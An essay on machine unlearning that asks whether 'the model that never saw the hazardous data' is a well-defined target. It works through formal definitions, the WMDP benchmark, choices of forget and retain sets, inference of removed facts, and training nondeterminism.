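# Is the Model That Never Saw the Hazardous Data a Well-Defined Target?

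## What it means to say a model is as if it never saw the data

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that a chosen part of its training data no longer influences it. The usual aim is a model that is as if it had never seen those data, which is a counterfactual standard. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and for most of the next decade research on unlearning served privacy law, chiefly the European right to have personal data erased. More recently, researchers have applied it to dangerous knowledge in large language models, such as knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid.

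A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. Training starts with random weights. It runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted that text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The trained model has no separate entry for each document that a developer could find and delete. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, pointed out that each update depends on all the updates before it, so one example affects every update that follows.

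The examples whose influence the developer wants to remove make up the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The obvious remedy is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone, so that the forget set cannot have influenced it. Because retraining takes so much computation, unlearning algorithms instead adjust the original model's weights, with far less computation, to produce an unlearned model that should be equivalent to a retrained one.

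### Why dangerous knowledge became a target

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) began *Making AI Forget You* with an email in which the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, told researchers that some participants had withdrawn their data. Deleting rows from a database is easy, but researchers had already trained thousands of models on those records. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, called this motive access revocation and distinguished it from model correction, in which a developer wants to repair the damage from training on something undesirable. Removing hazardous knowledge is a form of correction. Liu thought correction could have looser guarantees, since the law does not require it and people are willing to deploy models they judge safe enough.

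The argument for removing hazardous knowledge relies on the weakness of the main alternative, which is training models to refuse harmful requests. Users find ways around these refusals, known as jailbreaks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that unlearned models are inherently safer because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model lacks. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes both researchers and policymakers proposing unlearning as a way to limit harmful uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists more robust removal of unwanted capabilities as a need, particularly for models whose weights anyone can download and train further. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, were less hopeful, rating privacy as the most viable use of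 unlearning and the removal of dangerous knowledge as harder, since a model may rebuild a lost capability from harmless knowledge it has kept.

Li and colleagues also introduced what has become the usual test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing questions about the most sensitive material would help attackers, so the question writers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of that material instead. The first version had 4,157 questions. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning method, breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A model's hazard score is the share of these questions it answers correctly, and random guessing scores 25%.

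Unlearning can bring the score close to that figure. Li and colleagues used a method called CUT to lower the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. The model lost only 1.5 points overall on MMLU, a broad academic exam, but it lost much of its ordinary knowledge of virology and computer security. Models that haven't undergone unlearning score far higher. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists scores between 78.1% and 86.4% on biology for four open models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists scores from 58.6% to 78.2% on chemistry.

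However, a model with no hazardous knowledge could score well above the 25% expected from random guessing if it has good exam technique. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of keeping hazardous documents out of training data, reports that models scored about 50% on the biology set when shown only the answer options, and that three models all got the same 405 questions right this way. An unlearned model that scores exactly 25% may therefore be worse at such exams than a model that never saw the data.

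### The formal definitions

When training is deterministic, the same data always give the same weights, and the target of unlearning is fairly obvious, as Ginart and colleagues remarked. There is one retrained model, and the unlearned model should equal it. Large neural networks are not trained deterministically. Bourtoule and colleagues listed several sources of randomness, including the starting weights, the contents and order of the small batches of examples, and the timing of parallel computations. A number called the training seed fixes the deliberate random choices, and a developer who retrains with another seed will get somewhat different weights, though how different is an empirical matter. Any particular retrained model is therefore one draw from the spread of models that the same procedure could have produced. This spread is called the reference distribution, and *Erased, but Not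 Gone* (2026) uses nearly the same name for it.

Let R stand for the model that comes out of training from scratch on the retain set, and U for the model that comes out of training on everything and then unlearning. Both are random, because both depend on random choices along the way. Exact unlearning, which Ginart and colleagues first defined for the deletion of a single data point, requires U and R to have the same distribution. In other words, for every set S of possible models,

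Pr[U ∈ S] = Pr[R ∈ S].

Retraining satisfies this trivially. Almost nothing else does for a large network, so most theoretical work relaxes the equality. The most common relaxation comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one record. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, required two inequalities to hold for every set S:

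Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

Here e is the constant 2.718..., ε limits how far the two probabilities may differ as a ratio, and δ adds a small allowance. When both ε and δ are zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning. The upper and lower inequalities stop the unlearning procedure from producing any kind of model much more often or much less often, respectively, than retraining would. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) still give this (ε,δ) definition as the formal one in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. Proofs that a method meets it exist mainly for simple cases such as linear models.

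Both definitions compare one procedure with another. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) makes this explicit by defining unlearning with respect to a named training algorithm. If the developer changes the architecture or the number of passes through the data, R changes, and so does the target, even though the retain set is the same. In everyday talk, people ignore this and speak of *the* model that never saw the data, and technical papers do the same. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) writes the retrained model as a single symbol, calls it the field's de facto gold standard, and a few lines later states a definition in terms of probabilities. This imprecision does little harm until someone asks whether a particular model that is about to go on sale meets the standard. A single model has no distribution of its own, so neither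 definition answers that question directly.

Whether a model was trained on the forget set is a fact about its history, and inspecting its weights alone cannot settle it. Bourtoule and colleagues observed that a different seed is enough to give two models different weights even when their training data is the same. They added that training on different data can also produce the same weights. Liu gives a simple example of this. If a set of points lies exactly on a straight line, fitting a line to them gives the same result with or without any one of the points, as long as at least two remain.

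### A worked example

Suppose a developer retrains many times on the retain set with different seeds and finds that 10% of the retrained models score above 40% on WMDP. The 40% threshold is arbitrary, and always picking the longest option would exceed it on the biology questions. Let S be the set of all models that score above the threshold. The definition covers every set of models, including S, even though S is defined by a test of behaviour.

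If ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, then e^ε is about 1.65. The upper inequality caps the probability that the unlearning procedure yields a model above the line at 1.65 × 0.10 + 0.01, or about 17.5%. The lower inequality requires 0.10 to be at most 1.65 times that probability plus 0.01, so the probability must be at least 0.09 / 1.65, or about 5.5%. Falling within this range is necessary but not sufficient to meet the definition, because the same inequalities must hold for every other set of models.

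If none of the retrained models had scored above 40%, the unlearning procedure could still have met the definition while producing such models up to 1% of the time, because δ is 1%. In the original case, retraining produces a model that scores above 40% one time in ten, so a single unlearned model with a score of 45% does not show that the procedure failed. Nor would a score of 27% show that it succeeded, since many procedures unrelated to retraining can lower a score.

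### What the imagined model is for

Work on hazardous knowledge uses the model that never saw the data as the goal of the method, the standard for tests, and the basis for claiming that the result is safe. A description precise enough for one of these uses may be too loose for another.

The model that never saw the data can be a fairly vague goal. Bourtoule and colleagues asked for a model that "could plausibly have been trained" without the data, and any typical draw from the reference distribution meets that goal. CUT's goal is even less precise. It pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text in a direction computed from prompts that call the model a novice rather than an expert, without needing a retrained model. If such a method works, the vagueness of its goal hardly matters.

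*Erased, but Not Gone* distinguishes between comparing an unlearned model with the original, which shows how much has changed, and comparing it with the reference distribution, which shows whether the change is consistent with retraining. The second comparison requires the tester to fix a training procedure and know how much its results vary. A five-point gap between an unlearned model and a retrained one means little if retrained models commonly differ from each other by eight points, but a good deal if they differ by one. Evaluations using WMDP usually skip this step because they compare the unlearned model with the guessing rate. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the benchmark measures the suppression of a capability but does not test equivalence to retraining, which seems right.

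The safety claim also requires that the retrained models be harmless, and no definition of unlearning guarantees this. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a retrained model may still get items in the forget set right by generalising from the remaining data. Alkhatib and colleagues make a similar point with generative models that reproduce copyrighted content absent from their training data. In the worked example, an exact unlearning procedure would produce a model above the 40% line one time in ten, just as retraining does. Anyone worried about pathogens would prefer a procedure that never produced such a model, but that procedure would fail as unlearning because it would violate the lower inequality (0.10 is more than 1.65 × 0 + 0.01).

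For safety, only an upper limit on hazard matters, and it must hold for the one model that the developer releases. The hazard score is an imperfect guide to whether a model meets that limit. Li and colleagues held that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge to make a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* more cautiously treats the score as a result on a forced-choice test, which does not directly establish differences in the capacity for real misuse. But if the score were a good guide and every retrained model scored below an agreed limit, it would not matter which one the released model matched. If one in ten scored above the limit, a developer could truthfully say that the released model is as if it never saw the data without establishing whether it is dangerous.

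## Specifying which data the comparison model must not have seen

Both definitions of unlearning compare the unlearned model with models trained on the retain set, so someone must first decide what the retain set contains. When a person asks a company to delete their records, the request specifies what to exclude, at least in principle, but finding those records in a processed corpus can still be hard. In *OriginBlame*, Xue (2026) tested a system that stores each training record's authors alongside it. On 219,555 Wikipedia pages, Xue reports that the system reduced over-deletion from a factor of 101, when whole datasets were deleted, to a factor of 1.3.

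A developer can record who wrote a document when collecting it, but people will disagree about whether the document is hazardous. The developer also has to decide what to train on in place of the removed text, and whether to remove text derived from it too. Each decision changes the retain set or the training procedure, and therefore the reference distribution, before anyone picks a training seed.

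### Listed examples or everything of their kind

A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model usually starts with a sample of documents. The biology sample that accompanies WMDP has 24,453 documents, according to *Deep Ignorance*. The goal could be a model that never saw those documents, or one that never saw any similar ones either.

Triantafillou and colleagues call the pursuit of the first goal untraining and would keep the word "unlearning" for the second, although most of the literature uses it for both. Let D be the training data, S the sample, and S_full the complete set of examples in D that capture some behaviour or concept B. Write A(D) for the model that training algorithm A produces from D. The two targets are then

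untraining: A(D without S)

unlearning: A(D without S_full).

In both cases, the distribution of the result should be indistinguishable from that of the target. The algorithm receives only S, so to reach the second target it must generalise from the sample to examples that nobody has identified. If S contains every example of B, the two targets are the same.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between untraining data and removing a concept with a dataset of shapes from which someone wants to remove one star and two circles. A model trained on the rest still classifies circles correctly, because many other circles remain, but it gets the star wrong. Untraining should reproduce this pattern, whereas removing the concept "circle or star" should leave a model that fails on both. Similarly, if thirty review articles describe the same laboratory technique and the developer has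 listed five, untraining those five may require no change to the model.

For hazardous knowledge, people clearly want the wider target, but it is much less well defined. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that a sample smaller than S_full doesn't uniquely specify B, and that in practice nobody may be able to list every instance. Five articles about growing one virus are a sample of texts about that virus, but also of texts about growing viruses and of texts about virology in general. An unlearning algorithm will generalise from the five articles in some way, and the articles can't be used to determine whether it generalised correctly.

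Outsiders often can't inspect an open model's training data, so they may not know whether the sample S was in D. If it wasn't, D without S is the same as D, and the original model already meets the untraining standard, however much it knows about pathogens.

Some capabilities may have no S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which a vision model could learn from almost any images, and they exclude such cases from their definition. Some skills that would make a language model useful to an attacker, such as working out why an experiment failed, seem more like edge detection than like a fact about one virus. Removing every text that contributes to that skill would remove much of science and engineering.

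### Where hazardous text ends

If the developer does want to remove everything of the kind, someone must draw a boundary between dangerous biology and the ordinary biology around it. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents 542 questions, written by 15 specialists with doctorates, to test which requests models refuse. It includes only questions on which reviewers reached consensus. Of these, 249 concern a very narrow set of catastrophic risks, and the paper recommends excluding this material from training data. Another 149 concern research with notable potential for misuse that vetted scientists should still be able to ask about. The remaining 144 cover biology that a model should always discuss, including some topics deliberately close to the line.

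So experts can agree, at least about single questions. But the scheme gives a developer two boundaries to choose from, and Marshall and colleagues describe the threshold of risk as "currently a gradient, not a solid line". A training document is also harder to classify than a question, because it may have one dangerous page and twenty harmless ones.

The choice of boundary has measurable effects even where the categories are unusually clear. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Because a database records which organism each protein comes from, they could define viral data in six nested ways, ranging from influenza A alone to all viruses plus any other proteins that closely resemble viral ones.

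Maiwald and colleagues trained models using four of these definitions. Excluding proteins from human-infecting viruses removed 0.11% of the entries, while the widest definition removed 4.8%. In models with 650 million weights, the narrower filter raised the prediction error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats (a unit of that error) compared with an unfiltered model, and the wider filter raised it by 0.161. Deleting 42 times as much data therefore had about 1.6 times the effect. They trained each model only once, so differences in random seeds may account for part of the gap between the two filters.

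With ordinary text, the boundary usually depends on a classifier and a threshold. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from a web corpus while keeping biology, as a stand-in for removing something dangerous. They had to decide whether virology belonged with medicine or biology, and they counted exam questions on it as medicine in their tests. They removed from 3% to 50% of the tokens (the word fragments that language models process) by changing the classifier's threshold, and each setting leaves a different retain set.

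The unit of deletion mattered even more. Rathi and Radford compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. They measured the damage by how many times more computation the filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For models with 1.8 billion weights, the factor was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. Document filtering leaves behind medical sentences in documents that are mostly about something else, and models can learn from those sentences. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from occasional quotations.

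### What takes the place of the removed text

Under the formal definition, the developer runs the same training algorithm on less data, but "the same algorithm" is ambiguous. If it means the same number of passes through the data, the new run is shorter. If it means the same number of steps, the developer must repeat the remaining text more often or replace the removed data with something else.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built the comparison model differently in two experiments. For language, the original model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, while the comparison model trained only on the English, so it lacked Korean and also had half as much training. For arithmetic, they replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English text and kept the number of training steps the same.

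Maiwald and colleagues also fixed the number of steps, so under their widest filter each remaining protein appeared about 5% more often. The filtered training runs in *Deep Ignorance* repeated some data and added some substitute scientific documents. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023), a theoretical paper on privacy, defines deletion as replacing one record with another, so the size of the database never changes.

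These choices probably matter little when the forget set is a thousandth of the corpus. They matter more when a broad filter removes 5% or 10%, and the subject of the substitute text matters too. Replacing virology with other biology should make the comparison model better at biology than replacing it with general web pages. If an unlearned model is worse at biology than the comparison model, the difference may be partly due to the substitute text.

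Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. One replaced the tokens with a placeholder, and the other left them in place but did not train the model to predict them. With the second method, the model still processes the medical text as context for the words that follow, so whether it has "seen" that text depends on what the developer means by the word.

### Text that descends from the removed text

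Cao and Yang, as quoted by Triantafillou and colleagues, originally wanted systems that could forget "certain data and their lineages". A lineage includes anything people or programs made from the data, such as a review article that paraphrases a removed protocol, or practice questions generated by a model that had trained on it. Deleting only the protocol before retraining leaves these derived texts in the retain set.

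Chourasia and Shah show that retraining can reveal a deleted record when the choice of which other records remain depends on it. In their example, the "model" is the sum of the records in a database, which holds −2, 2 and a secret record that is either −1 or 1. The published sum is therefore −1 or 1. If it is negative, everyone with a negative record asks for deletion; otherwise, everyone with a positive record does. The secret record is deleted in either case. Retraining on what remains gives 2 if the secret was −1, and −2 if it was 1. Anyone who knows how people react to the published sum can therefore infer the secret from the new model, even though it was perfectly retrained without that record.

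They then prove that the problem can arise even under a definition designed for requests that depend on earlier models. Some algorithms match retraining exactly and still let an adversary identify a record deleted at the i-th edit, for i above 3, with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3), which is over 99% at the tenth edit. Their alternative definition requires the result to be close to the output of some process, not necessarily retraining, that had access to neither the deleted record nor any request influenced by it.

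This argument is about privacy, where leaking a single bit can be a serious failure. A protocol for making a pathogen contains far more than one bit, and the pattern of what is missing from a corpus is unlikely to reveal it. For hazardous knowledge, the dependence matters mainly when the retained text contains content from the removed text, as the review article does.

A model whose lineage includes the forget set doesn't always inherit the capability. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues used unlearning to suppress a capability, then trained a new model from random weights to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The new model's lineage includes the forget set, but when they trained it further on that set, it regained the capability much more slowly than the suppressed model did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never had the data. A strict rule about lineage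 would reject this model even though it behaves much like one the rule would accept.

Some evidence also points the other way. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which one model, told to be obsessed with cats, wrote sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes came to favour cats as well. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. A preference for cats is also very different from knowledge of a laboratory procedure. Still, nobody inspecting the numbers would have filtered them out.

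Better records only partly solve this problem. Xue's system stores the direct link from a source to a training record but doesn't trace intermediate processing, so it would not reveal that a model had learned from a source and later written a document under its own name.

### What a model can know without the documents

Even a carefully drawn retain set may contain the removed knowledge in another form, the simplest being a near-copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers then deleted these 50-token sequences from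 the training data and trained again from scratch.

When the filter removed only exact matches, the retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. A much stricter filter, which removed any passage sharing five consecutive tokens with a deleted sequence, reduced this to about 1%. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for a random sample of the sequences the models could still complete and found near-copies of every one. The sequences that models completed under the strict filter were increasingly predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model creatively reinventing a deleted text, which suggests that the deletion rule was at fault.

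In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the test on a model from the open OLMo-2 family, as one of ten experiments in a single training run. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences verbatim without having seen them verbatim in training. The earlier study used a different model and training set-up, so the gap between 40% and 74.4% means little, but the effect clearly isn't limited to one laboratory's models.

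A model can also infer a fact that no document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by giving five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337" and training ten copies of GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about their distances and directions from other cities. The statements used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added some noise to the distances, and no single statement identified a place. After training, the models could often identify City 50337 as Paris, or name its country and typical food, without any of the statements in the prompt.

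The models did consistently better than a baseline, but the paper calls the ability unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and if that trend has continued, current models will infer more. The task was easy in one respect, because the models had already learned a great deal of geography and had only to place one more point on the map. But a model trained on most of published biology is in a similar position when a single protocol is missing.

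Some facts can also be deduced from others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a model that had apparently unlearned that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still retained the facts that the firm is known for its work with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. An evaluator could infer the removed fact from these. To rule out such inferences, *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as removed only if it cannot be deduced from the remaining facts using specified rules. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), the widely used benchmarks TOFU and MUSE do not account for this possibility.

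A model that never saw the forget set can fail this stricter standard. A model retrained without the document about Brookfield Place would still know both of the other facts, as it should. *DUSK* (2025) even tests whether knowledge found in both the forget set and the retain set survives. To satisfy the deductive standard by retraining, a developer must add harmless premises to the forget set until the deduction fails. There may be several ways to do this. In the Toronto example, removing either fact blocks the deduction, so the standard permits at least two comparison models.

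Results from the protein models suggest that removing documents can still work. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some viral families, performance fell mainly on those families, and the models didn't readily make up the loss using data from other viruses.

Further training on permitted data recovered some of the lost performance, though. After the most strictly filtered model with three billion weights was trained on measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins, the correlation between its predictions for viral proteins and the measured effects rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model, but the same training closed only 33% of the gap on a separate set of viral tests. How much a model can reconstruct seems to depend heavily on the domain and the task, so it isn't safe to assume that a model can reconstruct either everything or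 nothing about pathogens.

### One small corpus

Specifying the excluded data involves many choices, as an invented example shows. A developer has 1,000 documents of equal length and wants a model that knows nothing about making a fictional toxin, veltrin. Twenty documents explain how to make it, but only ten of them are on a list. Forty textbook chapters cover the class of compounds that veltrin belongs to, without naming it. A model trained on all of these documents wrote 15 chemistry exercises, which don't name veltrin either. The other 925 documents are ordinary, but one of them, a safety notice, mentions which class veltrin belongs to.

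The key fact, that veltrin spoils unless the maker dries it cold, appears in all 20 documents about making veltrin. The chapters and the exercises both state it as a rule for the whole class.

| What the developer removes | Documents removed | Documents left | Remaining route to the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listed documents | 10 | 990 | Unlisted documents state it |
| The listed documents and the exercises | 25 | 975 | Unlisted documents state it |
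| Everything about making veltrin | 20 | 980 | Safety notice, with chapters or exercises |
| Everything about making veltrin, and the exercises | 35 | 965 | Safety notice, with chapters |
| Everything about making veltrin, and the chapters | 60 | 940 | Safety notice, with exercises |
| Everything about making veltrin, the chapters and the exercises | 75 | 925 | None |

The boundary question arises only if the developer goes beyond the list, so there are three ways to draw the forget set. The developer can also keep or remove the exercises, which makes six possible retain sets. For each retain set, the developer can shorten the training run, repeat the remaining documents or add substitutes. This gives 18 training procedures, each with its own reference distribution, and someone could describe any of them as training a model that never saw the hazardous data.

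These procedures don't produce equally safe models. Fifteen leave original documents from which a model could still infer the fact. Another removes all 75 documents but replaces them with new text, which may restore the rule about cold drying if it includes other chemistry books. Only two certainly prevent the inference, and they also remove 55 documents that contain no instructions for making veltrin. Removing everything about making veltrin plus the one safety notice would prevent the inference while losing far fewer of those 55 documents, but a filter for dangerous chemistry would probably miss the notice.

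## Measuring how much retrained models differ from one another

Retraining twice on the same retain set with the same procedure usually gives two different models. If they behave in almost the same way, it does no harm to speak of *the* model that never saw the data. But if only one has inferred that veltrin spoils unless the maker dries it cold, the phrase doesn't specify which of them the unlearned model should resemble.

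### Where the differences come from

The training seed fixes the deliberate random choices, such as the starting weights and the shuffling of documents into batches. In many procedures they include dropout, which switches off random internal units at each step so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

The seed does not control the arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4, and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

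Training involves enormous numbers of such sums. The chips that usually compute them, graphics processors (GPUs), split each sum into parts and work on the parts in parallel. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes two ways of combining the parts. In a static reduction, the software and the shape of the data fix the order of addition, so the same machine gives the same result every time. In an atomic reduction, the order depends on how the chip schedules its work and can change from run to run.

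Each rounding difference is tiny, but training can magnify it. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small ten-category image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, holding the other sources fixed. Pairs of models disagreed on 10.7% of the test images when only the starting weights varied, 10.5% when only the low-level arithmetic varied, and 10.7% when everything varied. Accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of a percentage point.

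Any one source of randomness is enough to change the course of training, so their effects don't add up. Summers and Dinneen also changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 10.4 points. Both ended at about 90%, but when they repeated this with other weights, the finished models varied about as much as if every source had been random. In linear models, for which most of the proofs about unlearning hold, a change of this size left training almost unaltered throughout.

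Small language models show a similar pattern. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes models with 300 million weights, five for each type of randomness. The standard deviation of their prediction error was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105, although five runs allow only a rough estimate.

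### Whether a fixed seed makes the target unique

A developer can try to eliminate these differences by fixing the seed and making the arithmetic deterministic. Summers and Dinneen report that deterministic arithmetic reduced their library's speed by about 15%. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) examines the deterministic options in PyTorch, a widely used training library, including how complete and reliable their documentation is.

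These options work on one type of chip at a time. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), results can usually be reproduced on a single device, but different GPU designs are not guaranteed to add numbers in the same order. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) warns that models trained on different GPU types can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

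A training run can be repeated exactly on one fixed machine, even for fairly large models. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) continued training existing language models on a single GPU while recording the document order, the seeds and the size of each update step. Replaying the record reproduced all 2,775,208,960 weights of the largest model exactly. The experiments did not cover training spread across many GPUs, which is how developers train the largest models.

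Even if a training run can be repeated exactly, the target remains undecided, because different seeds produce different models and nothing in the retain set favours any one of them. A developer who names a seed has picked one draw from the reference distribution. "The same run without the forget set" is ambiguous even when no randomness remains, so using the original model's seed, which is arguably the natural choice, doesn't settle the target either.

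Suppose a program trains a model on ten documents, numbered 1 to 10, reading them in order in batches of two. For simplicity, the model is a single number that starts at 0, and each document's value is its number. Each update moves the model halfway towards the average value of the batch. The developer wants the same run without document 3.

| What happens to document 3 | Batches | Final model |
|---|---|---|
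| It stays (the original run) | 1+2, 3+4, 5+6, 7+8, 9+10 | 7.58 |
| Every later document moves up one place | 1+2, 4+5, 6+7, 8+9, 10 | 8.27 |
| It leaves a gap, and document 4 counts as a full batch | 1+2, 4, 5+6, 7+8, 9+10 | 7.61 |
| It leaves a gap, and document 4 pulls only as hard as before | 1+2, 4, 5+6, 7+8, 9+10 | 7.51 |
| A second copy of document 10 replaces it | 1+2, 10+4, 5+6, 7+8, 9+10 | 7.80 |

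Moving the documents up changes every later batch and leaves document 10 alone in an incomplete final batch. If the developer discards that batch, the model ends at 6.53. Leaving a gap keeps the later batches intact, but the developer must decide how much weight to give document 4. Substituting another document keeps every batch full but gives that document extra influence. Reusing the original shuffling seed will generally put the nine remaining documents in an order unrelated to the original one. Each of these runs excludes document 3 and involves no randomness, and each is a reasonable reading of "the same run without it".

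Abdullah X deals with this problem by choosing one interpretation and specifying it in full. Dummy text with no influence on training takes the removed document's place in the batch, and the other documents have the same influence as before. This interpretation needs another rule for any stretch of training in which every document has been removed, because the usual update method can change the weights slightly even when there is nothing to learn from. Abdullah X skips these updates and acknowledges that performing them would define a different target.

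The different readings also led to different weights in a real language model with 162 million parameters. Abdullah X compared the chosen version with two others, one that dropped the removed documents from their batches and one that repacked the remaining documents into full batches. Both ended with different weights from the chosen version in all four deletion tests. The repacked version was 3.24 units away from the chosen one after the removal of 20 documents from early in the run, 3.19 after the removal of 1,013 documents scattered throughout, and 1.95 after the removal of 203 late documents.

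These distances don't measure differences in behaviour, so Abdullah X uses them only to prove that the models differ. Still, the distances seem to depend more on how early the runs diverge than on how much data the developer removes, as Summers and Dinneen's results would suggest. If the same holds for complete training runs, removing an early document while keeping the seed would change the final model about as much as changing the seed. There would then be no special reason to define the target by the original seed, and the whole reference distribution would be a better choice.

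### Models that fit the data equally well

Statisticians noticed long before language models existed that very different models can fit the same data. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) describes an experiment in which Leo Breiman retrained a neural network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

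Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, made the idea precise. Let H be a class of models, h₀ a baseline model, err(h) the share of examples that a model h gets wrong, and m a chosen margin. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose error is within that margin of the baseline's:

{h in H : err(h) ≤ err(h₀) + m}.

Predictive multiplicity exists when some model in this set disagrees with h₀ on at least one example. Marx and colleagues measure it with discrepancy and ambiguity. Discrepancy is the largest share of examples on which any single model in the set disagrees with h₀. Ambiguity is the share of examples on which at least one model in the set disagrees with h₀, and it can be much larger than discrepancy because different models may disagree with h₀ on different examples.

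Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they differ. Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers each get 90 out of 100 inputs right. They never disagree if they make the same ten mistakes, and they disagree on 20 inputs if none of their mistakes overlap. Statistically independent mistakes would overlap on one input on average, giving 18 disagreements. The general limit on discrepancy is 2 × err(h₀) + m, which is 20% here if the margin m is zero. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers had 90% accuracy and 10.7% disagreement, about half the limit.

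The limit becomes much looser as accuracy falls. Two models that each score 45% on WMDP might answer the same 45% of the questions correctly, or they might share no correct answers. Equal hazard scores are therefore weak evidence that two models know the same things.

Marx and colleagues measured these quantities for models that predict which criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one made different predictions for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which model within that margin was chosen.

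These figures describe what is possible within the Rashomon set, and ordinary retraining may never produce such extremes. Marx and colleagues found the conflicting models with an algorithm that maximised disagreement. Using linear classifiers let them solve this search exactly. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, say that listing the whole set is infeasible for more complex models. They sampled it instead by applying dropout to a finished model, which gave them 5,000 variants at each of ten settings without retraining.

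The Rashomon set differs from the reference distribution used in unlearning. A model belongs to the Rashomon set if its error is low enough, whatever data it was trained on. The original model, which was trained on the forget set, will usually fit the retain set well enough to belong, so membership can't show that unlearning has worked. The Rashomon set also assigns no probabilities to its models, and both formal definitions of unlearning need them. A training run that goes badly can also produce a model that falls outside the Rashomon set but is still a legitimate draw from the reference distribution.

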